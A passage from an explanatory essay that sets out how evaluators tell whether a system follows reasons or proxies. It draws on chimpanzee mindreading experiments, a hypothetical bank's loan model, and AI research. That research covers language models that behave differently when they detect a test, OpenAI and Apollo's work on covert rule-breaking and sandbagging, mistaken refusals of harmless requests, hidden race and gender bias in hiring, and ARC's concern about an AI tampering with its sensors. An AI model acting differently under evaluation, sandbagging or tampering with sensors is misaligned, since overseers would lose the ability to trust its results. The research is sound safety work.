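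Halina also argues that the problem is not specific to animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel noticed in 1958 that if a scientific theory uses unobservable things to connect one observation with another, we can always remove them and connect the observations directly, though he did not conclude that scientists should. If the mere ability to remove unobservable things counted against mindreading, it would count equally against every theory that includes them.

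### The goggles experiment

Povinelli and Vonk thought a different kind of experiment could avoid their argument. Adapting a suggestion by Heyes, they imagined a chimpanzee playing with a red bucket and a blue one. She can see nothing with the red bucket over her head, but she can see through the blue one. Later she sees people wearing the buckets for the first time and can beg for food from one of them. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she cannot be relying on how people in blue buckets behave, because she has never seen one before. Psychologists call this the *goggles method*. It works only if the cue is arbitrary, as the colour is here, and the subject has never watched others with it.

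The lecture notes *Nonhuman Mindreading* describe a 2015 version for chimpanzees by Karg and colleagues. A chimpanzee could try to steal food from either of two boxes, but a human would remove the food if she saw the chimpanzee reaching for it. Both lids looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the human could see through one of them. The chimpanzee could know which one only from its earlier experience with the lids. The chimpanzees tended to reach into the box with the opaque lid. The researchers included a control condition in which the human was absent when the chimpanzee chose, to check that the chimpanzees did not simply prefer that lid. In a companion experiment on gaze following, the chimpanzees did not use their experience in this way, so the evidence comes only from the competitive task.

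The result counts against any rival explanation in which the chimpanzees had learned how people behave behind such lids. But *Nonhuman Mindreading* points out that they may have learned only about the lids. A chimpanzee that has learned which lid is see-through could avoid reaching wherever there is a clear line between a person's eyes and its own arm. To do this, it would need better knowledge of which objects block a line of gaze, but no concept of seeing.

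Lurz agreed that goggles tests cannot rule out such a rival explanation, and proposed testing whether a chimpanzee understands that something can look different from how it is. In his design, a dominant chimpanzee takes real bananas, which are yellow, and ignores fake ones, which are orange. A subordinate chimpanzee learns from toys that a red screen makes yellow things look orange. The experimenters then put a real banana behind the red screen. The dominant has a clear line of gaze to a yellow banana, so a subordinate that relies on line of gaze should expect the dominant to take it, whereas one that understands appearances should expect the dominant to leave it because it looks orange.

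Buckner found a rival explanation for this design too. A yellow toy behind the red screen and an orange toy in the open seem at first to offer the same opportunities for action. The subordinate could put both situations in one category, and therefore expect the dominant to treat a yellow banana behind the screen like an orange one. No further control can rule this out, because anyone who learns how the screen changes the look of things also learns how it changes what they are inclined to do with them. Still, each design has made sceptics credit chimpanzees with more sophisticated abilities. Their explanation began as a rule about which way a competitor was facing and ended as an ability to group situations that look quite different, which some researchers would already call mindreading.

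### Severe tests

A result can fit a hypothesis without supporting it. Halina (2015) illustrates this with a bathroom scale in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*. Suppose a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more shows a runner at 50 kilograms both before and after a marathon. The readings are good evidence that she lost no more than five kilograms. They also fit the claim that she lost no more than half a kilogram, but they are no evidence for it, because the scale would have given the same reading if she had lost 800 grams. Following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Halina says that data support a hypothesis only if they come from a *severe test*, one that would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false.

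On her view, the experiments were a severe test of the mindreading hypothesis, because it would have counted against that hypothesis if the subordinate had ignored whether the dominant could watch. The behaviour-reading hypothesis was compatible with either result, so the results do not support it.

Halina is right that a rival hypothesis gains no support from a result if it would have fitted any result. It is less clear that the mindreading hypothesis passed a severe test. If chimpanzees do not read minds but follow a suitable rule about which way their competitors face, the experiment would have given the same positive result. Halina answers that such rules are unlikely to match the predictions of mindreading in one experiment after another. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about how likely the rules are, and it does not come from the experiments.

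Halina therefore asks sceptics for independent evidence that their proposed cue influences the animals. Some objections have met this standard. One is that a dominant animal that knows where the food is may head straight for it and scare the subordinate away. Researchers already knew that subordinates react to dominants in this way. Pfungst's explanation of Clever Hans also met the standard.

For systems that learn from examples, the sceptic can often meet this requirement easily. Anyone with the bank's file can check whether tidiness predicts the recorded verdicts, and experiments have repeatedly found that trained networks pick up features of this kind. A tester who suspects tidiness therefore has better grounds than someone who invents a new rule for chimpanzees after each experiment. A suspicion about something the file does not record, such as the applicants' shoe sizes, would deserve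 no attention.

### Results that converge

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008), Call and Tomasello accept that a sceptic can almost always explain a single experiment by a rule about behaviour, but they reply by pointing to the number and variety of the experiments. They list ten kinds of evidence that chimpanzees understand goals and sixteen that bear on whether they understand perception and knowledge. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could reach for food through a silent door or one it had learned was noisy, while a human competitor had her head down and could not see. Chimpanzees preferred the silent door from the first trials. In another, a person turned on a light with his foot, either with his hands full or with his hands free and no evident reason to use his foot. Chimpanzees raised by humans copied the use of the foot more often when his hands had been free.

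A sceptic needs a different rule to explain each of these results, and Call and Tomasello see no evidence that the chimpanzees had the experiences they would have needed to learn those rules. They add that many of the experiments copy studies of human infants, so anyone who dismisses the evidence for chimpanzees should dismiss it for infants too.

Halina explains the reasoning behind this reply. If situations that lead to the same response have only one thing in common, that thing is probably responsible for the response. A competitor may fail to see food because her eyes are closed, she has turned away or a barrier is in the way. If chimpanzees treat all these situations alike, the obvious common element is that she cannot see the food.

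Lurz thinks the experiments share another element, the lack of a direct line of gaze. Halina accepts that a single observable cue shared by all the experiments would undermine the case for mindreading, but denies that there is one. Buckner points out that a line of gaze can count as one cue or as a combination of several, depending on how it is described. The lack of a direct line of gaze does not explain the choice of the silent door, so the sceptic needs a second rule about sound. Two rules are not many, so the agreement between experiments makes mindreading more probable but is far from proving it.

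The bank can check whether the lender makes the same decision when bank records show an inability to repay in one file, a tax return shows it in another and a court judgment shows it in a third. Agreement across the files is weaker evidence that the lender responds to the inability itself if all three kinds of document appeared in training, because the lender may have learned a separate rule for each. The most informative signs are new to the lender and can affect its decision only through what they imply about repayment.

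### A dispute partly about words

Buckner suspects that the two sides also disagree about what it takes to represent something. We recognise cows by their looks, mooing and smell, so a horse dressed as a cow, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool us. A determined sceptic could say that we have never represented cows, only a combination of looks, moos and smells. Most people would reject this claim, but Lurz's recipe produces it as easily as it produces rivals to mindreading. The same problem of choosing a content arose with the frog and the fly.

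Buckner's solution extends Dretske's argument about learning, which Bergman applied to the frog. An animal represents what a rival sees if it gets better at detecting what others see by learning new cues, dropping old ones and combining them. Researchers could test whether chimpanzees learn to ignore the gaze of a blind competitor. They could also show a chimpanzee the barriers from one position and the food from another, so that it must combine the two views to work out which food is safe.

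Buckner appeals to the animal's needs to argue that this learning aims at seeing rather than at lines of gaze. A subordinate animal wants to avoid a beating, and a rival's line of gaze matters to it only as a sign of what the rival sees. Buckner does not think the argument always works. Chimpanzees seem to choose stones for cracking nuts by weight, but they might represent only the effort of lifting them. Effort matters to a chimpanzee for its own sake, so the appeal to needs does not rule this out.

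The appeal to needs is hard to apply to a trained lender. The closest thing the lender has to a need is whatever its training rewarded, which may have been agreement with a clerk who preferred tidy forms.

The bank can avoid much of this dispute, because tracking depends on how the lender responds to evidence and not on what it represents. Suppose that, under a complementary proxy hypothesis, the lender uses every sign of the ability to repay, gives each the right weight, and drops a sign when it learns that the sign has become uninformative. Such a lender tracks the ability to repay. The hypothesis then conflicts only with the claim that the lender represents that ability as a reason for its decision, which is a claim about awareness. The bank still needs to know whether the lender will keep responding properly to evidence it has not been tested on.

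### A theorem about passing tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines this problem for language models. Developers put a model through a finite set of tests and, if it behaves well, often conclude that it is aligned, meaning roughly that it follows the intended norms everywhere. Santos-Grueiro offers a theorem to show that the conclusion does not follow. It concerns *policies*, which give the probability of each response in each situation, and it has three assumptions:

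1. The evaluator observes the system's behaviour in only a finite number of situations.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on a signal correlated with testing.
3. At least two hypotheses about the system imply the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour in some untested ones.

A test cannot show whether a system responds to reasons or only to correlated signs if both hypotheses predict the same response probabilities in every situation tested. The probability of a test transcript depends on the evaluator's questions and the probabilities of the system's responses. Both are the same under the two hypotheses, so every transcript is equally probable under both. Any rule for judging transcripts will therefore pass the system equally often whichever hypothesis is true, and even a perfect result cannot rule out any hypothesis that predicts it.

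The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already states that the two hypotheses agree in every case observed. The proof does not need the second assumption. A lender that will start favouring people with red hair in 2030 satisfies the first and third today, even if it does not notice whether anybody is testing it. Logically, then, the theorem adds little to the ordinary problem of induction, that no finite number of observations guarantees what will happen in other cases. Engineers face the same problem with bridges and still trust them. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges the connection to induction and presents the theorem as an illustration that holds under stated conditions.

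An evaluator can normally estimate a system's failure rate by testing it on a random sample of the cases it will face. This does not work if the system behaves differently during testing because it responds to a feature that the test cases share and the real cases lack.

In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents had to cross a bridge over lava, and the bridge always had guardrails during testing. One agent avoided the lava whatever the surroundings, while another avoided it only when it detected plenty of guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes, the first failed 9 times and the second 8 times. When the guardrails were missing half the time, the first agent's failures rose to 24 and the second's to 48,381. A handful of episodes without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but even a million more with them would not. An evaluator who suspects that an agent relies on the guardrails can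 remove them, so the difficulty is knowing which feature to remove.

### How likely such systems are

By the theorem, a set of hypotheses survives the tests, but the theorem does not give the probability of each. Suppose the bank considers three possibilities before testing: that its lender tracks the ability to repay, that it always follows tidiness, or that it follows payslips in tests and tidiness otherwise. A perfect result on many files where tidiness and payslips point to different decisions rules out the second possibility. The table shows how the bank's probabilities, in per cent, change depending on whether it initially thinks test-dependent lenders are rare or common.

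| Hypothesis | Rare: before | Rare: after | Common: before | Common: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the ability to repay | 50 | 98 | 50 | 71 |
| Always follows tidiness | 49 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Follows payslips only in tests | 1 | 2 | 20 | 29 |

The test raises the probability of tracking in both cases, but tracking remains 50 times as likely as test-dependence in one case and 2.5 times as likely in the other, no matter how many files of the same kind the bank adds. The theorem is therefore alarming only if there is some reason to think that test-dependent systems are fairly likely.

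A language model can behave one way when told it is being tested and another way in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small public language model. It answered "refuse" to every new request when its instructions included a particular announcement of a test, and "comply" when they included an announcement of ordinary use. An evaluator who used only the test wording would have seen a model that always refused. Santos-Grueiro offers the demonstration as a reply to the common argument that such models are unlikely because training favours simple rules and an exception for tests makes a rule more complicated.

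This shows that a language model can have such a policy. But Santos-Grueiro trained the model to behave in both ways, so the demonstration does not show that a model would become test-dependent without such training.

The model's policy was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements of tests and ordinary use, the model gave the expected answer in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9 per cent). In two thirds of cases it neither refused nor complied. It refused about as often when the announcement was of a test (458 of 1,440 cases) as when it was of ordinary use (501 of 1,440), so it had apparently learned certain phrases rather than the difference between the two situations. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the policy changed in about 84 per cent of cases. This reads too much into the figure, because most of the failures were answers in the wrong format and the model never answered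 "comply" to a reworded test announcement.

Ordinary training may still allow test-dependence. If every training case carries signs that someone is checking the answers, training puts no direct pressure on the system to lose or acquire an exception for unchecked cases. A bias towards simple rules would make such an exception less likely. Rewards could make it more likely if the behaviour that developers reward in training conflicts with something else the system has learned to do.

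### Signs of being tested

A system shows *evaluation awareness* when its behaviour depends on signs of a test, whether or not it knows it is in a test and plays along. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes fragility, where a system happens to work properly only in the format its tests use, from strategic dependence, where it uses the signs to pursue different aims in different settings. An evaluator who sees only the tests cannot tell these apart.

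Signs of testing are harder to control for than a proxy like tidiness. The bank can compare tidy and untidy forms while holding the payslips fixed, but it cannot run a test in which the lender is not being tested. It can only hide the signs it knows about, and the lender may respond to others. Better tests can also be easier to recognise, because a set of files built to separate tidiness from the ability to repay is itself a sign of a test.

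In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions in their evaluations fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

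The change in behaviour is better evidence than the remarks in the reasoning. A model can mention a test without acting on the thought, and it can act on something it never mentions, as the loan model did with nationality. A system can also be wrong about the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed in a check that did not exist, and removing real signs of testing would not have affected that belief.

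### Refutations, bounds and probabilities

Under either argument, a bad result still counts against a hypothesis. If a lender repeatedly refuses untidy applicants whose documents clearly show that they can repay, its decisions do not reliably track the ability to repay. The lender may recognise that it is being tested, but this does not weaken the conclusion much, because training would be unlikely to produce a lender that behaves badly only in tests.

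Good results can set a limit on failures. If a lender makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen files, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3 per cent of files like those. To extend the limit to ordinary business, the bank has to allow for signs of testing. Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for this:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the most that moving from testing to ordinary use can change the probability of any behaviour. *I* is the mutual information, in natural units, between what the system observes and whether it is in a test. If its observations carry no information about which setting it is in, *I* is zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

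Suppose 20 per cent of real files carry a reference number from the payments system, and test files never do. If tests and real business are equally common, *I* is about 0.075 and the formula allows a difference of up to 39 percentage points. The exact limit here is 20 points, because the lender can treat only the numbered files differently. It could pass all 1,000 tests and fail on every numbered file. The bank's limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 0.3 per cent to 20.3 per cent.

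The bank can remove the problem by checking real decisions. If it picks 1,000 at random after the lender has made them, nothing in the files can show which ones it will check. The limit of 0.3 per cent then applies to ordinary business, at least until the applicants change. But wrong decisions may already have harmed some applicants, and checking afterwards is too late where a single failure would be disastrous. Real files also contain few cases in which tidiness and payslips point to different decisions, so the audit is better at measuring how often the lender goes wrong than at showing why.

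Tests that are hard to recognise can change the ratio between the probabilities of tracking and test-dependence when ordinary tests do not. The bank that thought test-dependent lenders common considered tracking 2.5 times as likely as test-dependence after its first tests. Suppose it now mixes ten untidy applications with excellent payslips into the lender's normal work, and a test-dependent lender would mistake each for real business half the time, independently of the others. Such a lender would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving all ten, whereas a tracker would be practically certain to do so. If the lender approves all ten, tracking becomes about 2,560 times as likely as test-dependence. But if the files share a sign that reveals they are tests, a test-dependent lender would also approve them all, and the ratio would stay at 2.5 to 1.

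## Detecting different mechanisms inside a system

Two lenders may approve the same applicant through different mechanisms, one responding to her payslips and the other to her tidy form. If the bank could inspect the mechanism behind each approval, it might tell the lenders apart even when they agree on an application. The theorem about behavioural tests does not rule this out, because it assumes an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs.

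Inspection could also help with a lender that follows payslips only in tests. Such a lender must contain some mechanism that distinguishes tests from ordinary business. If an inspector found this mechanism, they could switch it off and see whether the lender still followed the payslips.

### Decoding, use and exclusive use

A neural network processes each input in a series of steps, called *layers*, which produce long lists of numbers, called *activations*. An inspector might claim that some formula can recover an applicant's ability to repay from these numbers. Researchers call this recovery *decoding*. A stronger claim is that the lender uses the information, so that changing it inside the network changes the decision. An even stronger claim is that the lender uses only this information.

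A common way to decode a factor is to average the activations for applicants who can repay and subtract the average for those who cannot. The result is a *direction*, and the further a new applicant's activations lie along it, the more they resemble those of people who can repay. But in the bank's original file, nearly everyone who could repay was also tidy, so the direction would reflect tidiness too. The inspector therefore needs dissociating cases, such as untidy applicants who can repay, as much as a behavioural tester does.

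Successful decoding also doesn't show that the lender uses the information. The networks that learned to classify joined images by the digit, for example, still contained some information about the photograph. If the activations store only the applicant's income and debts, an elaborate decoder might also subtract the debts from the income itself, even if the lender doesn't.

To find out whether the lender uses a factor, the inspector has to intervene on it. Suppose the lender's last step is to calculate 2*a* + *t* and approve if the total is above zero. *a* is 1 if the applicant can afford the instalments and −1 if she cannot, and *t* is 1 for a tidy form and −1 for an untidy one. Changing *t* from 1 to −1 never changes a verdict, because 2*a* always outweighs it. But if the inspector sets *t* to −40, the lender refuses everyone. This shows that tidiness can affect the decision, but not that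 it has ever determined one. It might do so for borderline applicants, whose *a* falls between −1 and 1. If *a* is 0.3, a tidy applicant scores 1.6 and is approved, while an untidy one scores −0.4 and is refused.

A lender that tracks the ability to repay may still use tidiness as evidence of it, but tidiness then affects the decision only through the lender's estimate of that ability. To check that the decision depends on nothing else, an inspector could hold the estimate fixed, vary the rest of the activations within their normal range, and see whether the verdict stays the same. Like any finite set of tests, this could miss an influence that matters only in unusual cases.

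### Harm and refusal

When a language model refuses a harmless request, it may have mistaken the request for a harmful one or refused for some other reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated this in three public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' activations at the end of the user's request and after the formatting markers that follow it, just before the model begins to answer.

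At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. These mistakes are dissociating cases because harm and refusal do not go together in them. At the end of the request, the activations for the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, but after the formatting markers they grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

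Zhao and colleagues then added a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to the activations for harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 per cent of the time, and adding the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. Since both led to refusal, this test could not show that the directions did different things.

They therefore changed the task by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that now treated the request as harmful should answer "Certainly", while one that was only more inclined to refuse should answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved answers to harmless requests towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

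This is good evidence that the two directions affect the model differently, but weaker evidence that one of them represents harm itself, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and probably also differed in topic and style. However, the harmless requests that the models refused mostly fell on the harmless side, even though they came from a collection chosen to provoke mistaken refusals. This counts against the idea that the direction responds only to alarming words.

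The harmfulness measure can also serve as a filter that classifies a request by which average it is closer to. The table shows the percentage of requests that the filter classified correctly, among those the model itself had handled wrongly.

| Model | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
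| Qwen2 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Most of the mistaken refusals therefore do not seem to come from misjudging the request. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn to refuse because of harmless features of their training examples. The mistaken answers are more mixed. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests the model answered fell on the harmless side, so the model may not have recognised them as harmful. These shares are rough, because Zhao and colleagues used a simple cut-off and acknowledge that another might be better.

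### Finer signals of harm

A single direction may not capture everything about harm that influences a model. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied 11 categories of harm using closely matched pairs of requests. One pair consists of a harmful request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and a harmless request for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Such pairs reduce the risk that the direction reflects topic or style.

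For each category they calculated a harm direction *c*, and from all the categories together a general harm direction *g*, scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

*r* = *c* − (*c* · *g*)*g*

For example, if *c* is (3, 4) and *g* is (1, 0), the remainder *r* is (0, 4), which has no component in the general direction. Park and colleagues added these remainders to the activations for harmless requests in three models. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models much more likely to say that a request could cause harm. Several other remainders had little effect, so they seem to encode mainly the topic.

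Here too, a larger increase in judgements of harm did not bring more refusals. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse only 1.0 per cent of the requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points, and the model refused 7.1 per cent.

Most of the remainders increased general harm in later layers, and by more than random directions did, even though they contain none of the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers add them. For example, suppose one layer contains the numbers *x* for general harm and *y* for something else, and the next layer calculates general harm as *x* + 0.5*y*. Adding 4 to *y* leaves general harm unchanged at the first layer but raises it by 2 at the next. So removing a factor's direction at one layer doesn't guarantee that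 the factor has stopped influencing the decision, because later layers may rebuild it from what remains.

### Race and gender in hiring

Researchers have also used intervention to remove the influence of features that should not affect a decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real IT résumés with names that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the models to avoid bias. With little other context, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

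The gaps grew when the prompts were more realistic. Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

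Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models, which they could do because those models' parameters are public. They found directions for race and gender using a separate set of invented decisions. For each direction *u*, scaled to length 1, they calculated a neutral value *b*, halfway between the averages for the two groups. They then replaced every activation *v* with

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

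If one group averages 6 along the direction and the other averages 2, the neutral value is 4, and the edit sets every candidate's value to 4, whether it started at 7 or 1. Karvonen and Marks made this edit in every layer, which makes it harder for later layers to rebuild the information.

The edit cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every case and under 1 point in most. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 per cent, so it did not close the gaps simply by making the models give everyone the same answer.

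Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names. Each listed an affiliation with either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory University). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, but editing the race direction reduced this gap too, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find that direction.

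This is strong evidence that the models used race and gender in these decisions, since the edit only moved candidates to a point between the two groups. But it does not show that the models judged the candidates on merit after the edit, because a model that ignores race can still favour tidy résumés.

### Later studies of the same bias

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the same résumés to test seven models from the outside, with a language model suggesting which features to vary. Five models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, usually by 3 to 5 percentage points. These gaps are smaller than the 6 to 12 points in the earlier study, perhaps because these models reasoned before they answered. On invented loan applications, two Gemma models approved formally written applications more often than informal ones, by 3.3 and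 4.4 points, without giving the tone as a reason. These two models are mild real counterparts of the bank's tidiness system.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models Japanese-format résumés and found a similar bias. A woman's name raised a candidate's score by about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, and the effect was statistically significant in four of the models. Telling the models to ignore gender made almost no difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the effect.

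Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13 per cent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than others. The researchers compared ten models with their earlier versions and found that this training had increased all three effects.

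These results strengthen the evidence for the bias, but none of the three studies repeated the internal editing. Karvonen and Marks also cite earlier work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two small models. Their edits roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed. The success of editing in four models may therefore not carry over to others.

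### When a model encodes race but its decisions look fair

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma-3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13 per cent of applications with Black names and 27.27 per cent of those with White names. Its verdicts differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew steadily through the layers until just before the last layer.

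To see whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations for 32 White applicants whom the model had approved. At certain middle layers, the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Shifting the activations for rejected Black applicants in the opposite direction turned far fewer refusals into approvals. They conclude that the model retains racial information relevant to its decisions but suppresses its influence.

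The experiment shows that the information can reach the decision, but the largest dose was about 40 per cent of the size of the activations, while the natural difference was only about 1 per cent. That is like setting *t* to −40 in the simple lender. The best evidence about ordinary use comes from the 1,500 pairs, where changing the name had almost no net effect. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same racial group, which changed far fewer verdicts. But those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number changed the activations less.

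Intervening on a feature can change a model's decisions even if the model does not usually base them on that feature. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise by comparing activations for sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with activations for sentences by beginners. In a hiring task, adding this direction raised Gemma-2-2B's acceptance rate from 49.6 to 74.6 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8 per cent. Subtracting it from Llama-3-8B cut acceptances from 95.3 to 41.2 per cent, although they report that Llama normally relied on other attributes when choosing candidates.

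They also argue that a person's gender and race affect how much expertise a model attributes to them, even when its outputs do not differ. The evidence for this is unclear, because the note to their main chart reports no significant differences by gender or race.

A model can also recognise a group without relying on that recognition. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports an edit to a Gemma-2 model that reduced its bias about professions by 6 per cent while slightly improving its accuracy on names. A bank that wants a fair lending model therefore need not remove every trace of race from the model's activations, but it does need to know whether and when race affects the decisions. The hiring experiments show that a model can pass a simple test and still use race once the prompt contains more detail.

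Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that it is absent. Tripathy and Buckmann searched their model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features. They found no feature that corresponded to race, even though the average difference between the groups was clear. They suggest the information may be spread over many features.

### Looking for an unusual mechanism

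All these researchers knew which feature they were looking for. A bank that has never thought of tidiness would not know to look for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, hopes to develop a method that works without naming the proxy in advance. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the problem. The idea, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, is to learn how a system normally produces an output and then flag cases where it produces the same output in a different way.

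Suppose the bank has checked a set of approvals and found that the lender based each one on an estimate of what the applicant could afford. If a new approval did not depend on such an estimate, the bank would examine the file, whatever the lender had relied on instead. But if the lender had relied on tidiness from the beginning, that would be its normal mechanism, and the method would detect nothing unusual.

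ARC is mainly concerned with much more powerful systems. An AI system might choose actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show afterwards. Smiling faces on a camera are a good sign that people are happy, as long as the camera works. But the system would also predict smiling faces if an action fed the camera a false picture of them. If tampering with the sensors is easier than making people happy, the system may choose to tamper. Engineers could improve the sensors after each failure, but ARC worries that the system would then appear to work well for a long time before failing catastrophically.

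Inspection might help because the two predictions seem to have different causes. Normally, the system predicts that its sensors will agree because they all record the same world. With tampering, it predicts that they will agree because someone designed the false readings to be consistent. ARC asks whether mechanisms this different can always be told apart without an impractical amount of computation.

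### Why 561 looks like a prime

ARC's closest example of a hard case comes from testing whether a number is prime, meaning greater than 1 and divisible only by 1 and itself. The *Fermat test* for a number *n* involves choosing a smaller number *a*, called the base, and finding the remainder when *a*<sup>*n*</sup> is divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers fail for most bases, but 561 passes for every base even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17.

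It passes by coincidence. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*<sup>560</sup> also leaves remainder 1 on division by each of these primes that does not divide *a*, and *a*<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the primes does divide *a*, both remainders are 0. Therefore 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*<sup>561</sup> − *a*, and so does their product, 561.

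A prime passes the Fermat test because it is prime, whereas 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 happen to divide 560. Someone who used the test as a definition of "prime" would not notice the difference. This becomes a serious problem in a search. A program looking for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every base cannot find a prime, but it can find 561. ARC has the same worry about a system that searches for actions with good predicted readings.

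The *Miller–Rabin test* shows that 561 is composite by checking intermediate steps of the calculation. Since 560 is 35 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, we can reach 2<sup>560</sup> by starting at 2<sup>35</sup> and squaring four times.

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>35</sup> | 263 |
| 2<sup>70</sup> | 166 |
| 2<sup>140</sup> | 67 |
| 2<sup>280</sup> | 1 |
| 2<sup>560</sup> | 1 |

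The final remainder of 1 is what a prime would give, but a prime could not give 67 just before it. If *x*<sup>2</sup> leaves remainder 1 on division by a prime, the prime divides *x*<sup>2</sup> − 1, which equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1). It must then divide one of those factors, so *x* leaves a remainder of either 1 or one less than the prime. If 561 were prime, the remainder before the final 1 would have to be 1 or 560, but it is 67. The number 561 divides 67<sup>2</sup> − 1 = 66 × 68 without dividing either factor, because its prime factors 3 and 11 divide 66 while 17 divides 68.

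### ARC's estimate

Efficient tests can separate primes from numbers like 561, so the example does not refute the conjecture that different mechanisms can always be told apart. ARC knows of no clear counterexample. It also seems odd that hidden structure could affect a calculation's output without leaving any detectable sign. Even so, the post's author gives only "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

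One reason for this doubt is that the conjecture covers every possible calculation. It would therefore have consequences for number theory as well as neural networks, so it is unlikely to be true without a special reason. The failure to find a counterexample is weak evidence for the conjecture, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what a counterexample would be.

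The history of primality testing provides another reason. People knew the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found an efficient test that also caught composite numbers like 561. There is no obvious automatic way to turn the older test into the newer one. Training might likewise produce a system that predicts sensor readings very well without giving anyone a practical way to learn which predictions involve tampering. An efficient method might exist but be much harder to find than the predictor.

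The 20 per cent is one researcher's guess about a very general claim. If the claim is false, no efficient method can tell some pairs of mechanisms apart, but payslips and tidiness need not be such a pair. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so even a strange counterexample would matter to its research. But if no efficient method could detect tampering, other approaches would have trouble too. Rewarding a system for honest answers cannot teach it to report a difference that no efficient procedure can detect, and understanding its internal workings would not reveal that difference either.

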